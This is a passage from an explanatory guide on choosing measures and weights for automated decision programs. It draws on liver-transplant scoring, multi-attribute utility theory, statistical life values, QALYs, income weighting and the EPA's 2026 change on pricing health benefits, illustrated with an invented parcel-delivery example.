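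The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain nine more years from it. The designers had chosen to measure benefit rather than need. But the 4.5 is nearly the same for everyone, so it hardly affects the ranking, and the score mostly reflects need, or how soon each person would die without a transplant.

A patient group had warned about the limit in 2015, three years before the launch. In October 2022 the health service updated the model's estimates because the score had rarely directed livers to patients with cancer in the scheme's first three years. The model had predicted that these patients would survive longer on the waiting list than similar patients without cancer. The update kept the five-year limit. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, quotes modelling in which some older patients who were too well to qualify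 for the list had a higher predicted benefit than many severely ill younger ones.

The invented example makes the loss to younger patients look more certain than it is. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who received a liver with people who did not. It estimates an average gain of 4.9 years for ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years for ages 30 to 49, 6.3 years for ages 50 to 69, and 3.7 years from age 70. By these estimates, people in their thirties and sixties benefit about equally. But the averages also include only the years within a fixed period, though a longer one, so they too understate the gain for anyone with decades to live.

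The short horizon interferes less with the scheme's other aim of reducing deaths on the waiting list. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the regional system it replaced, but think the move to a national list may explain part of the improvement. The official monitoring figures are mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, since the change, 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before it.

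A longer horizon would create a different problem, because it can give lower priority to people whose life expectancy poverty has reduced. Coots and colleagues discuss lung cancer models that predict how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, which researchers attribute to conditions such as low income, so these models can predict a smaller gain for them.

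Survival also leaves out what the wait is like. One patient told the charities that constant itching made sleep almost impossible and ruled out holding a job. A transplant that ends this is worth a great deal even if it adds no years, which is why health economists often count quality-adjusted life years instead. PSC Support backed recommendations to include quality of life in the score and to stop using age as an unadjusted variable in *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to the draft report of an official review. The charity agreed with the reviewers that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move on to implementation.

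### Checks a reviewer can run

The most useful check is to compare the proxy with a better measure on a sample. The better measure may be too expensive for everyday use, but a reviewer needs it only occasionally. The parcel company could ask a few hundred households to keep a sleep diary for a month and compare the diaries with its complaint records. The two sources should have different weaknesses. Jacobs and Wallach warn that a crime-risk score based on arrests will probably agree with other arrest-based scores, and that this agreement is falsely reassuring because they all miss crimes that lead to no arrest.

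The reviewer should then repeat the comparison for each group affected. Suppose the company can send its night vans through either of two districts (again with invented figures):

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Homes disturbed at night | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Complaints | 200 | 100 |

People in one in five disturbed homes complain in the north, compared with one in twenty in the south, perhaps because more people there rent and don't want to annoy a landlord. A program that minimises complaints will choose the south, which halves the complaints but doubles the number of disturbed homes. A reviewer who checked only one district might miss this problem, because they might find that the streets with more disturbance also have more complaints.

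Repeating a measurement when nothing important has changed also helps show whether it is reliable. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely improves that fast, so the reviewer should suspect the measure.

Some flaws in a measure have little practical effect. Coots and colleagues built two models of diabetes risk, one that used race and one that did not. The model without race was clearly less accurate for some groups, but 94% of people received the same screening recommendation from both. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where screening brings little gain or loss. In a simplified calculation, the more accurate model improved overall utility by only 0.2%. For the hospital software, by contrast, a better measure would have changed a large part of the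 patient list. A reviewer should therefore count how many decisions a better measure would change and ask what each change is worth.

For the last check, which requires no data, the reviewer asks people who know the work how the score could improve while the thing people want gets worse. A depot manager could cut recorded injuries by discouraging reports, or by giving the dangerous routes to contractors whose injuries are recorded by another firm. A company could cut recorded complaints to zero by disconnecting the phone line that receives them.

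The same question arises when a designer uses one language model to grade another's work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to such graders. If a longer answer with the same content gets a higher grade, the grader is partly measuring length. When a reviewer finds a loophole like this, the company can add a second measure that the same trick would not improve, such as a yearly survey of residents who have never complained.

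## Setting weights between different factors

The parcel company now has a measure for each factor, but the dispatch program still can't choose a plan. Plan A is the cheapest, plan C is the safest and quietest, and plan B falls between them on every factor. Someone has to decide how much of one factor is worth giving up for more of another.

### Adding up separate scores

Multi-attribute utility theory is the branch of decision theory that deals with this problem ("attribute" is the analysts' word for a factor with a measure). Its simplest formula scores each factor from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results:

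U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The weights add up to 1, so an outcome with the worst level of every factor scores 0 and one with the best level of every factor scores 1. If three factors had five levels each, the formula would let the managers judge only the three middle levels of each factor and three weights, instead of 125 combinations.

This requires the list to be decomposable in a strict sense called additive independence, which means that the value of one factor doesn't depend on the level of another. Two gambles test whether the managers' values meet this condition. Each gamble depends on a coin toss, and the cost is the same in every outcome.

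| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 injury, 500 homes disturbed | 4 injuries, 3,000 homes disturbed |
| Gamble 2 | 1 injury, 3,000 homes disturbed | 4 injuries, 500 homes disturbed |

Both gambles give an even chance of one injury or four, and an even chance of 500 homes or 3,000. The additive formula therefore gives them the same utility, half the injury weight plus half the noise weight. A manager who prefers gamble 2, because gamble 1 could bring both bad outcomes in the same year, has values that the formula can't represent.

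Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a formula that can. It needs weaker conditions. There must be one factor whose trade-off against each of the others stays the same whatever the levels of the rest, and people's attitude to gambles on that factor alone must not depend on those levels either. If both conditions hold for three or more factors, utility is either additive or multiplicative:

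1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Each k is the utility of having one factor at its best and all the others at their worst. If the k's sum to 1, the additive formula applies. If they sum to more than 1, K is between −1 and 0 and the factors are partial substitutes, so improving one is worth less when the others are already good. If they sum to less than 1, K is positive and the factors are complements. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a plane ticket and a hotel booking for the same day as an example of complements, since neither is much use alone.

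Take the manager who preferred gamble 2. Suppose that, with cost fixed, this manager gives a utility of 0.7 to a year with few injuries and a lot of noise, and 0.5 to a quiet year with many injuries. These add up to 1.2, and the formula becomes

U = 0.7u₁ + 0.5u₂ − 0.2u₁u₂

A year that is good on both counts scores 1 rather than 1.2. Gamble 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 and gamble 2 has 0.6, which agrees with the manager's choice.

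Keeney thought these two formulas were the practical ones for four or more factors, and that they could be good approximations even where the conditions hold only roughly. Poole and Mackworth suggest starting with separate terms and adding a product of two factors only where it is needed. A formula with a term for every combination needs as many numbers as the table it replaces. The parcel company's managers say they don't mind which gamble they get, so they can use the additive formula.

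### Asking about a swing instead of importance

Asking the managers how important safety is compared with cost won't produce a usable weight, because the question doesn't specify how much safety or how much cost. Most would say that safety is much more important. But if the plans differed by one injury in a hundred years and by $800,000 a year, the same managers might well choose the cheaper plan.

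In the formula, a weight multiplies a score that runs from the worst level to the best, so the managers have to rate the value of that whole move, which analysts call a swing. They imagine a terrible year with four serious injuries, a cost of $2.8m and 3,000 disturbed homes, in which they can improve only one factor to its best level. They choose to cut injuries from four to one, so that swing gets 100 points. Next they would cut the cost from $2.8m to $2.0m, which they judge to be worth 80% as much, so it gets 80. Cutting the disturbed homes from 3,000 to 500 gets 20. Dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

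If each scale is a straight line, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Injuries (weight 0.5) | Cost (weight 0.4) | Noise (weight 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.643 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 |

Plan B wins, although it isn't the best plan on any single factor.

The managers could also find the weights by looking for two improvements they value equally, which decision analysts call the trade-off procedure. They start again from the terrible year and compare the full cut in cost with a partial cut in injuries. If they would be equally happy to cut the cost from $2.8m to $2.0m or the average number of injuries from four to 1.6, then the cost swing is worth 80% of the injury swing, because 1.6 is 80% of the way from four to one. This takes more thought than handing out points, but each comparison is a choice that someone might really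 face.

People don't need mathematical training to answer such questions. For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney worked out the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The nurse had to balance running short against letting blood go out of date. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, and the session went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect that being willing to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education. (Some people aren't willing to put any number on an injury, which is a different difficulty.)

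### Implied prices

Weights are easier to judge as prices, because few people have any feeling for whether 0.5 is the right weight for injuries. The cost swing of $800,000 has a weight of 0.4, so each $200,000 is worth 0.1 of utility. Three injuries have a weight of 0.5, so avoiding one injury is worth about 0.167, or $333,000. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a year's disturbance to one home is worth $80. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this kind of exchange rate a "value trade-off", meaning the gain on one objective needed to make up for doing worse on another.

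With these prices, the program can add everything up in dollars:

| Plan | Cost | Injuries at $333,000 | Homes at $80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00m | $1.33m | $0.24m | $3.57m |
| B | $2.30m | $0.67m | $0.12m | $3.09m |
| C | $2.80m | $0.33m | $0.04m | $3.17m |

The order is still B first, C second and A last, because the prices are the weights in different units.

The managers can now argue about amounts they understand. They may be shocked that they would pay only $80 to give a household a year of undisturbed nights, or they may compare their $333,000 with the official values that governments use for injuries. The $333,000 is more than three times the $100,000 assumed in the double-counting example, where plan A won. If the price is uncertain, the managers should find out how much it could change before another plan ranked first.

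A program that only minimises cost implicitly gives every other factor a weight of zero. *Balancing Apples and Oranges* (Baecher, Gros and McCusker, 1975), a review of methods for siting power stations and other large facilities, points out that choosing an objective-looking criterion such as monetary cost doesn't make a decision objective, because someone still had to judge that cost was the right criterion.

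These are also only the managers' prices. Suppose the residents rate the three swings at 100 for injuries, 20 for the company's costs and 60 for noise. Then plan C scores 0.89 and plan B only 0.64. An analyst can find out whether groups really disagree this much. One study that Keeney describes used a questionnaire to measure how 89 clinicians and 30 parents of children with a cleft lip or palate weighed cost, speech, hearing and appearance. It found little difference among the clinicians or between clinicians and parents. A study of nuclear power stations on the New England coast worked out a separate utility function for each of four groups: environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local people. If the groups' weights lead to the same plan, nobody has to decide whose should count most.

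### Ignoring the range

Suppose a consultant adds a plan D, which has the same injuries and noise as plan C but costs more, at $3.6m. Nobody would choose it, but it doubles the range of costs from $0.8m to $1.6m, so the managers should now rate the cost swing at 160 points instead of 80. If they do, plan B still wins. If they keep the old weights because cost and safety seem just as important as before, adding plan D changes the decision, because the implied price of an injury doubles to $667,000 and plan C beats plan B by 0.80 to 0.72.

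People often adjust their weights too little when a factor's range changes. Researchers measure this by asking for weights over one range, changing the range, and asking again. They score the adjustment on an index where 0 means none and 1 means full proportion to the change in range. Von Nitzsch and Weber reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) that people adjusted less than the theory requires under both methods they tested. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) gives the average index in that study as 0.34. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat also reviews, people's weights did not respond to the range at all.

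The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 for the trade-off procedure. This is the best evidence for asking about swings, though swing weighting still leaves a good part of the error.

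Weights that are only partly adjusted for range can still lead to a bad choice. In Monat's example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer stretches each factor to a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of $200 fills the whole price scale. The cheapest car scores 7.0, and the most expensive, which is the best on everything else, scores 3.0. With weights fully adjusted for the range, the price weight would drop to 0.18 and the most expensive car would win by 8.2 to 1.8. But with an index of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting, the price weight would only fall to 0.51, and the cheapest car would still win narrowly.

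Monat proposes fixing the ends of each scale at what the decision-maker regards as terrible and excellent, rather than basing them on the available options. This would have solved the problem with plan D, because adding it wouldn't have changed the scale. Monat would then return to asking how important each factor is, arguing that people naturally think this way and that asking about swings on a fixed scale counts the range twice. The second argument seems wrong, because the range counts only once if the swing in the question runs between the same two ends as the scale. A company can therefore fix its scales and still ask about swings.

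A reviewer can check whether managers are accounting for the range by repeating the questions with a different range and converting both sets of weights into prices. The prices should stay the same even though the weights change. If the price of an injury rises whenever someone adds an expensive plan, the managers are ignoring the range.

### Splitting a factor, and other distortions

Weights can also depend on how finely someone divides the list. The company might list "noise" as one item, or split it into "engine noise", "slamming doors" and "reversing alarms". The three parts together should get the same weight as the whole. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied how people weigh objectives that an analyst has divided into more detailed ones. Early experiments of this kind suggested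 that a factor gains weight when it is divided.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers an explanation. People may start by giving every item an equal weight and then adjust too little. Suppose the managers' true weights are 0.5, 0.4 and, for noise, 0.1, and that they always stop halfway between equal weights and their true ones. With three items on the list, noise gets 0.22 and plan B just beats plan C. If noise is split into three items, the list has five, so noise starts with three-fifths of the weight and ends up with 0.35. Plan C then wins by 0.70 to 0.63, so whoever wrote the list has determined the choice of plan, perhaps without meaning to.

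*Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) argues that group averages can't show whether individuals have the bias, because averages drift towards equal weights anyway. In the experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), dividing a factor sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. So there is no standard correction, and analysts have to check each person separately. For *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), local residents and students weighed the effects of regulating a lake and river system using lists with different structures. The parcel company could ask each manager to weigh noise once as a whole and once in parts, some days apart, and compare the weight of the whole with the sum of the weights of the parts.

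The trade-off procedure is prone to anchoring, in which people stay too close to the number they start from. A manager looking for the number of injuries that matches a cut in cost starts at four and works down, and may stop too soon. If the manager stops at 1.9 when the true answer is 1.6, the cost swing looks worth 70% of the injury swing instead of 80%. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, collected answers from 336 people about choosing an apartment and found that anchoring significantly affected the weights. Asking for matches against the most important factor and then again against the least important one reduced the effect. Earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite found that swing weighting is also biased, giving too much weight to minor factors and too little to major ones.

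A popular alternative, the analytic hierarchy process, asks people to compare the factors two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. The method includes a check for consistency. If injuries matter twice as much as cost, and cost matters four times as much as noise, then injuries should matter eight times as much as noise. Many sets of answers fail this check. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, pairs of law students trained in the method produced 20 sets of criteria and weights, and the researchers had to discard 12 as invalid or inconsistent. Language models can also make the comparisons, but their answers are often inconsistent too. In *CritLens*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that only 57.3% of the comparison tables a model generated were consistent enough to use.

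Weights can pass the consistency check and still be wrong, because the comparisons are usually about importance in general and may not account for each factor's range. A designer who asks a language model for weights should give it the worst and best level of each factor, and should work out the trade-offs the weights imply between factors before using them.

### The Mexico City airport

In 1971 the Mexican government had to decide how to provide airports for Mexico City for the rest of the century. The growing city had hemmed in the existing airport. According to Borins, the Ministry of Public Works wanted to close it and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north. The ministry hired Richard de Neufville, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa as consultants, and they spent 50 working days on the project (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993, *Airport Development for Mexico City*).

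Their first model compared ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights between sites. It used six factors: cost, capacity, safety, noise, travel time to the airport, and social disruption. The team estimated probabilities for the effects of each strategy and worked with the country's director of airports to produce a utility function over the six factors. They then built a second model of how the government should proceed, which added less tangible factors such as political effects, prestige, and the flexibility to change course.

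Raiffa recommended improving the existing airport before making a huge, irreversible commitment to Zumpango, which was not what the client had wanted to hear. Keeney reported in 1975 that the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear.

Flexibility turned out to be very valuable. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented any building, and it gave up the land in 2001. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that a university team had compared two other candidate sites, Tizayuca and Texcoco, and favoured neither. The old airport meanwhile grew to handle nearly 40 million passengers a year. The government later began building a $13 billion airport at Texcoco, but a political decision stopped construction.

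The case shows that a small team could get a senior official to state trade-offs among noise, safety and money for a decision of national importance, and that the analysis could contradict the client's preferred plan. It doesn't prove that the weights were correct, since a single course of events can't test a set of probabilities and values. The trade-offs also came from only one official, and the people under the flight paths might have answered differently.

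### Learning weights from choices

Instead of asking for weights, a designer can show people pairs of outcomes, ask which they prefer, and let a program find the weights that best reproduce their answers. A common model assumes that people usually pick the outcome with the higher utility but make more mistakes when the two are close:

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(X) − U(Y)))

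Suppose the program fits this model to the managers' choices and finds that utility falls by 1 for each extra injury and by 3 for each extra million dollars. Then an injury lowers utility as much as an extra third of a million dollars, so the implied price is again $333,000.

With this approach, people don't have to name any numbers or say how important safety is in the abstract, because each question shows actual levels of each factor. Hundreds of people can answer in a few minutes each. If the company has records of past decisions, the program can learn from those without asking anyone, but it will also learn to neglect whatever those decisions neglected. If earlier managers always chose the cheapest plan, the program will give every factor except cost a weight of roughly zero.

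A more careful example comes from kidney exchange, in which patients who have a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems. They fitted a weight to each type of patient and used the weights only to break ties, so the public's preferences could never reduce the number of transplants.

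A system that bases its weights on people's moral judgments relies on those judgments staying consistent over time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking the same participants which of two patients should get a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, some much more often than others. They changed more on questions they found difficult and took longer to answer. This is roughly what one would expect if people waver when two patients seem almost equally deserving, and such wavering does limited damage to weights fitted to a large group. It matters more when a program learns one person's values from a single session, because nobody would notice that the answers were unsteady.

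Changes in wording are a worse problem because they push many people the same way. *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When that option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. A program trained on answers to the first wording would predict that people avoid gambling with lives, and one trained on answers to the second would predict the opposite. Collecting more answers to either question would only make the program more confident in its prediction.

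Stated weights and observed choices are most useful as a check on each other. In a 1960s study that Keeney describes, twenty US Air Force pilots supplied the numbers for a utility function that rated how safe a landing was, given the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the fuel left. Each pilot then chose the better situation in each of forty pairs. The researchers compared these choices with the ones the function implied and found the match satisfactory. The parcel company could do the same with a few dozen pairs of imaginary years, repeating some a week later and rewording others. If the managers keep choosing against their own weights, they should recheck the weights and consider whether the list is missing something they care about.

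## Putting a price on life, health and surroundings

The parcel company's weights imply a price of about $333,000 for a serious injury, though none of the managers proposed that sum. Governments set prices like this openly because they have to decide how much to spend on crash barriers, medicines and cleaner air. The managers can check their figure against the published ones.

### The value of a statistical life

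Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10m to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10m the value of a statistical life. Dividing one person's $100 by the 1-in-100,000 risk gives the same figure.

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique by economists at the American research institute Resources for the Future, explains where the estimates come from. Researchers infer what people would pay from choices such as taking a safer job or buying a bike helmet, and also ask them in structured surveys. The latest international review compared 277 studies covering 49 countries.

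The name is misleading. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, points out that the figure puts a value on reducing risks, not on life itself. The figure also applies only to small risks, since someone who would pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk of death might give up everything they own to escape a 1-in-2 risk. It doesn't measure what a person earns, either. In Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, lost output is only a third of the casualty-related cost of a fatal road collision, and pain, grief and suffering make up nearly all the rest.

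The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2m for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026. The department has raised the figure from $9.1m for 2012 to keep up with prices and incomes. The table compares its values for injuries (US Department of Transportation, 2024) with the British ones, all at 2023 prices.

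| | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Death | $13,200,000 | £2,411,659 |
| Serious injury ("incapacitating" in the US) | $1,254,700 | £271,003 |
| Lesser injury ("non-incapacitating" in the US, "slight" in Britain) | $246,900 | £20,892 |

Even at two dollars to the pound, the British value for a death would be little more than a third of the American one. Americans are richer on average, but not three times as rich, so much of the gap probably comes from the two governments' methods. They agree more closely on how injuries compare with deaths, and each values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death.

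### The delivery plans at official prices

With the American value for a serious injury, and the managers' own $80 for a home disturbed at night, the three plans cost:

| Plan | Cost | Injuries at $1,254,700 | Homes at $80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00m | $5.02m | $0.24m | $7.26m |
| B | $2.30m | $2.51m | $0.12m | $4.93m |
| C | $2.80m | $1.25m | $0.04m | $4.09m |

Plan C is now clearly the best. If the price of noise stays at $80, plan A is best when an injury is worth less than $90,000, plan B is best between $90,000 and $420,000, and plan C is best above that. The managers' figure of $333,000 falls in the middle range, and so does the British value unless a pound is worth more than $1.55.

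The choice of plan could also depend on the definition of "serious". If most of the injuries the company counts would be classed as non-incapacitating on the American scale, the right price is nearer $246,900 and plan B is again the better choice.

The managers had rated the full cut in cost at 80 points, against 100 for the full cut in injuries. To match the American price, they would have had to rate the cost cut at 21. Weights set by feel can be wrong by a factor of four and still look sensible, because "80% as valuable" sounds as reasonable as "a fifth as valuable" when no one has worked out what either means in dollars.

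The managers now need a reason for pricing their drivers' injuries at about a quarter of the American figure. They could still be right, since the official value is a national average and the two governments disagree on it.

### Quiet streets

In 2024 the US Department of Transportation had no general method for putting a price on noise, and it told applicants for transport grants to describe the benefit of quieter surroundings in words. But if an injury is priced at $333,000, the choice between plans B and C depends on the price of noise. Plan C is better if a year of undisturbed nights is worth more than $167 to a household, or about 46 cents a night. The managers' figure of $80 is below that, but it came from the same rough exercise as their price for an injury. If they adopt the American injury value instead, the choice no longer depends on the price of noise, because plan C is also the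 quietest.

Economists often price surroundings by looking at what people give up to enjoy them. Researchers in Boston and San Francisco, for example, studied which routes pedestrians chose. The department used such work to derive a value of about 10 cents per mile walked for each 1 mph reduction in the speed of traffic alongside. House prices are another source, because buyers pay more for a home on a pleasant street. But the department warns that a rise in land values mostly reflects benefits the analyst has already counted, such as shorter journeys, so adding it would count them twice.

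### Years of healthy life

A value for preventing deaths doesn't help much in judging a treatment that relieves pain without extending life. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. They can score other states of health with the kind of gamble used to value the holiday in Bangkok. Suppose a patient with constant itching can either live with it or take a treatment that restores full health with some probability and otherwise kills them. If the patient finds the two options equally good when the chance of success is 0.8, a year with the itching scores 0.8. A state that someone considers worse than death scores below 0.

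To value a treatment, an analyst adds up the scores over the years a patient can expect to live, with and without it. A drug that raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years adds 2 QALYs. If it costs £66,000 more than the existing treatment, each additional QALY costs £33,000.

NICE, the body that decides which medicines England's health service should pay for, compares that price with a threshold. The standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until the government raised it to £25,000 to £35,000. According to the conference abstract *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, the increase was confirmed on 1 December 2025, with effect from 1 April 2026. The invented drug would have been above the old range but is within the new one, although committees have some discretion in both cases.

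NICE says no government had changed its core threshold in the 26 years since its creation. It already recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold to add three to five more. The government raised the threshold partly for commercial reasons. The health minister Merron (2026) said in *Prescription Drugs*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government had agreed to the rise as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. If the health budget doesn't grow to match, the money for the extra medicines will come from other patients' care.

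### The disability objection

Poole and Mackworth, in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, describe a serious problem with these scores. Most sighted people think going blind would be very bad, partly because they would have to relearn how to deal with the world, so they give a year of blindness a low score. The method then implies that a blind person's life is worth less than a sighted person's.

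Suppose a year lived with blindness scores 0.6, and a £300,000 treatment would give either of two patients, one sighted and one blind, ten more years of life. The sighted patient would gain 10 QALYs at £30,000 each, while the blind patient would gain 6 at £50,000 each, well above NICE's standard range. A program that ranked patients by cost per QALY would treat the sighted patient first, simply because the other is blind.

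Poole and Mackworth mention one possible reply, which is to score outcomes as gains or losses from each person's own starting point, as people do according to prospect theory in psychology. Someone who has been blind for years would then lose nothing by remaining blind, so each extra year of life would count in full.

Another possibility is to ask blind people for the score. If they have adapted well, they may put it at 0.95, which removes most of the unfairness. But then preventing someone from going blind would gain only 0.05 QALYs a year, and a program might refuse to pay for treatments that save sight. Defenders of the original scores can fairly say that a low score for blindness justifies spending money to prevent it.

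The trouble comes from using one number to measure both how much it matters to prevent a disability and how much it matters to keep a disabled person alive. An analyst can separate the two by counting every added year of life as 1 for everyone, and using the quality scores only for changes in the years that people would have lived anyway. But this rule rates a drug that adds ten years of life the same as one that adds ten years and also restores the patient's sight during them. For a program that chooses between patients, this still seems a smaller fault than ranking people by disability.

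### Rich and poor households

Willingness to pay depends on what people can afford. Suppose the company's night vans must pass through one of two districts, and it asks the residents what a quiet year would be worth to them (with invented figures):

| | Hill | Vale |
|---|---|---|
| Homes disturbed if the vans go there | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Income per household | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Would pay for a quiet year, per household | $300 | $75 |
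| Total harm in dollars | $300,000 | $225,000 |

A program that minimises the total will send the vans through Vale, where they disturb three times as many homes. People in Vale may hate the noise just as much as people in Hill do, since both groups offered the same share of their income.

A distributional weight corrects for this by counting a poorer person's dollar for more. Under Bernoulli's rule, a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice as much money, so the weight can be average income divided by the household's income. If the average is $60,000, Hill's dollars count for half and Vale's count double. The harm becomes $150,000 in Hill and $450,000 in Vale, so the vans should go through Hill.

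Bernoulli's rule might overstate how much more a dollar matters to the poor. Economists can weaken its correction by raising the income ratio to a power below 1, where a power of 0 would mean no correction. In this example, the vans still go through Hill at any power above about 0.2, so the company doesn't need to determine the exact power.

The US Department of Transportation recommended no such weights in its 2024 guidance. It explained that an analyst would need to know the incomes of everyone affected, who ultimately gains when a business benefits, and who pays the taxes that fund a project. It argued that using national average values can partly or fully address the problem. Averaging does so here, because a single price of $131 per home, the average across the two districts, would again send the vans through Hill. The value of a statistical life is likewise the same for rich and poor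 travellers.

A single price can hurt poor people if they have to pay for the benefit. If a bus operator spends $14m for each death it prevents and raises fares to cover the cost, its low-income passengers pay for more safety than they would have chosen and may have less left for food or heating. A designer therefore also needs to consider who will pay for a benefit.

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

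On 12 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released its economic analysis of a new rule on pollution from gas turbines. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the analysis included a wider change in which the agency would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. Fine particles (PM2.5) are small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Samantaroy (2026), in *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*, reported that the analysis put the cost to industry at about $22.6m a year and gave no dollar figure for the benefits.

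The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected especially to single best estimates, and said it would continue to count emissions but would not price their effects until it was confident enough in its models. A spokesperson told Axios for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" the effect on health.

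Resources for the Future replied that the EPA had for decades published ranges and probability distributions alongside its best estimates. Costs are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis put a dollar figure on them and discussed their uncertainty in only six lines.

Uncertainty also matters less when benefits and costs are far apart. In early 2024 the agency estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would bring net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032, for $590m in compliance costs. Even the low estimate of the benefits would have to be about 38 times too high for the costs to exceed them. For the turbine rule, an official who distrusts the health models could work backwards from the cost. At $14.2m per death, the benefits cover the cost if the rule prevents about 1.6 deaths a year, before counting any illness. Judging whether it prevents at least two deaths a year is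 much easier than estimating the exact number.

Critics say that effects without a price are counted as zero in practice. A lawyer quoted in *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, a statement by the environmental group NRDC, accused the EPA of trying to erase the human cost of pollution "with zeros on a spreadsheet". Economists at Resources for the Future found some evidence for the general point when they analysed rules that the first Trump administration had considered repealing. In several cases, including a 2016 standard for oil and gas emissions, industry's savings alone favoured repeal, but the full comparison of costs and benefits showed a net loss to society.

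Those results show how a cost-benefit calculation changes when one side is left out, but officials may not base their decisions on the calculation. Jeff Holmstead, a senior air official at the EPA under George W. Bush, told Axios that in recent years the agency had mostly used dollar estimates of benefits to win support for its rules, and that he expected no change in outcomes. Michael Brauer, an air pollution researcher whom Samantaroy quotes, noted that the law requires the EPA to set national air quality standards based on health, not cost.

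The spokesperson's assurance could hold for a human reader, who can give weight to a paragraph about asthma, but it can't for a program that chooses by adding up dollars, because the program counts a missing dollar figure as zero.

Clean Air Task Force, Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and Sierra Club petitioned the EPA to reconsider the turbine rule, and a coalition of health and environmental groups challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In a separate case on 26 June 2026, the same court unanimously upheld the 2024 limit on fine particles, which had lowered the permitted annual average from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The EPA had asked the judges to throw out its own rule, arguing in part that its previous leadership had failed to consider the costs to businesses (Daly, 2026, *Appeals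 court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

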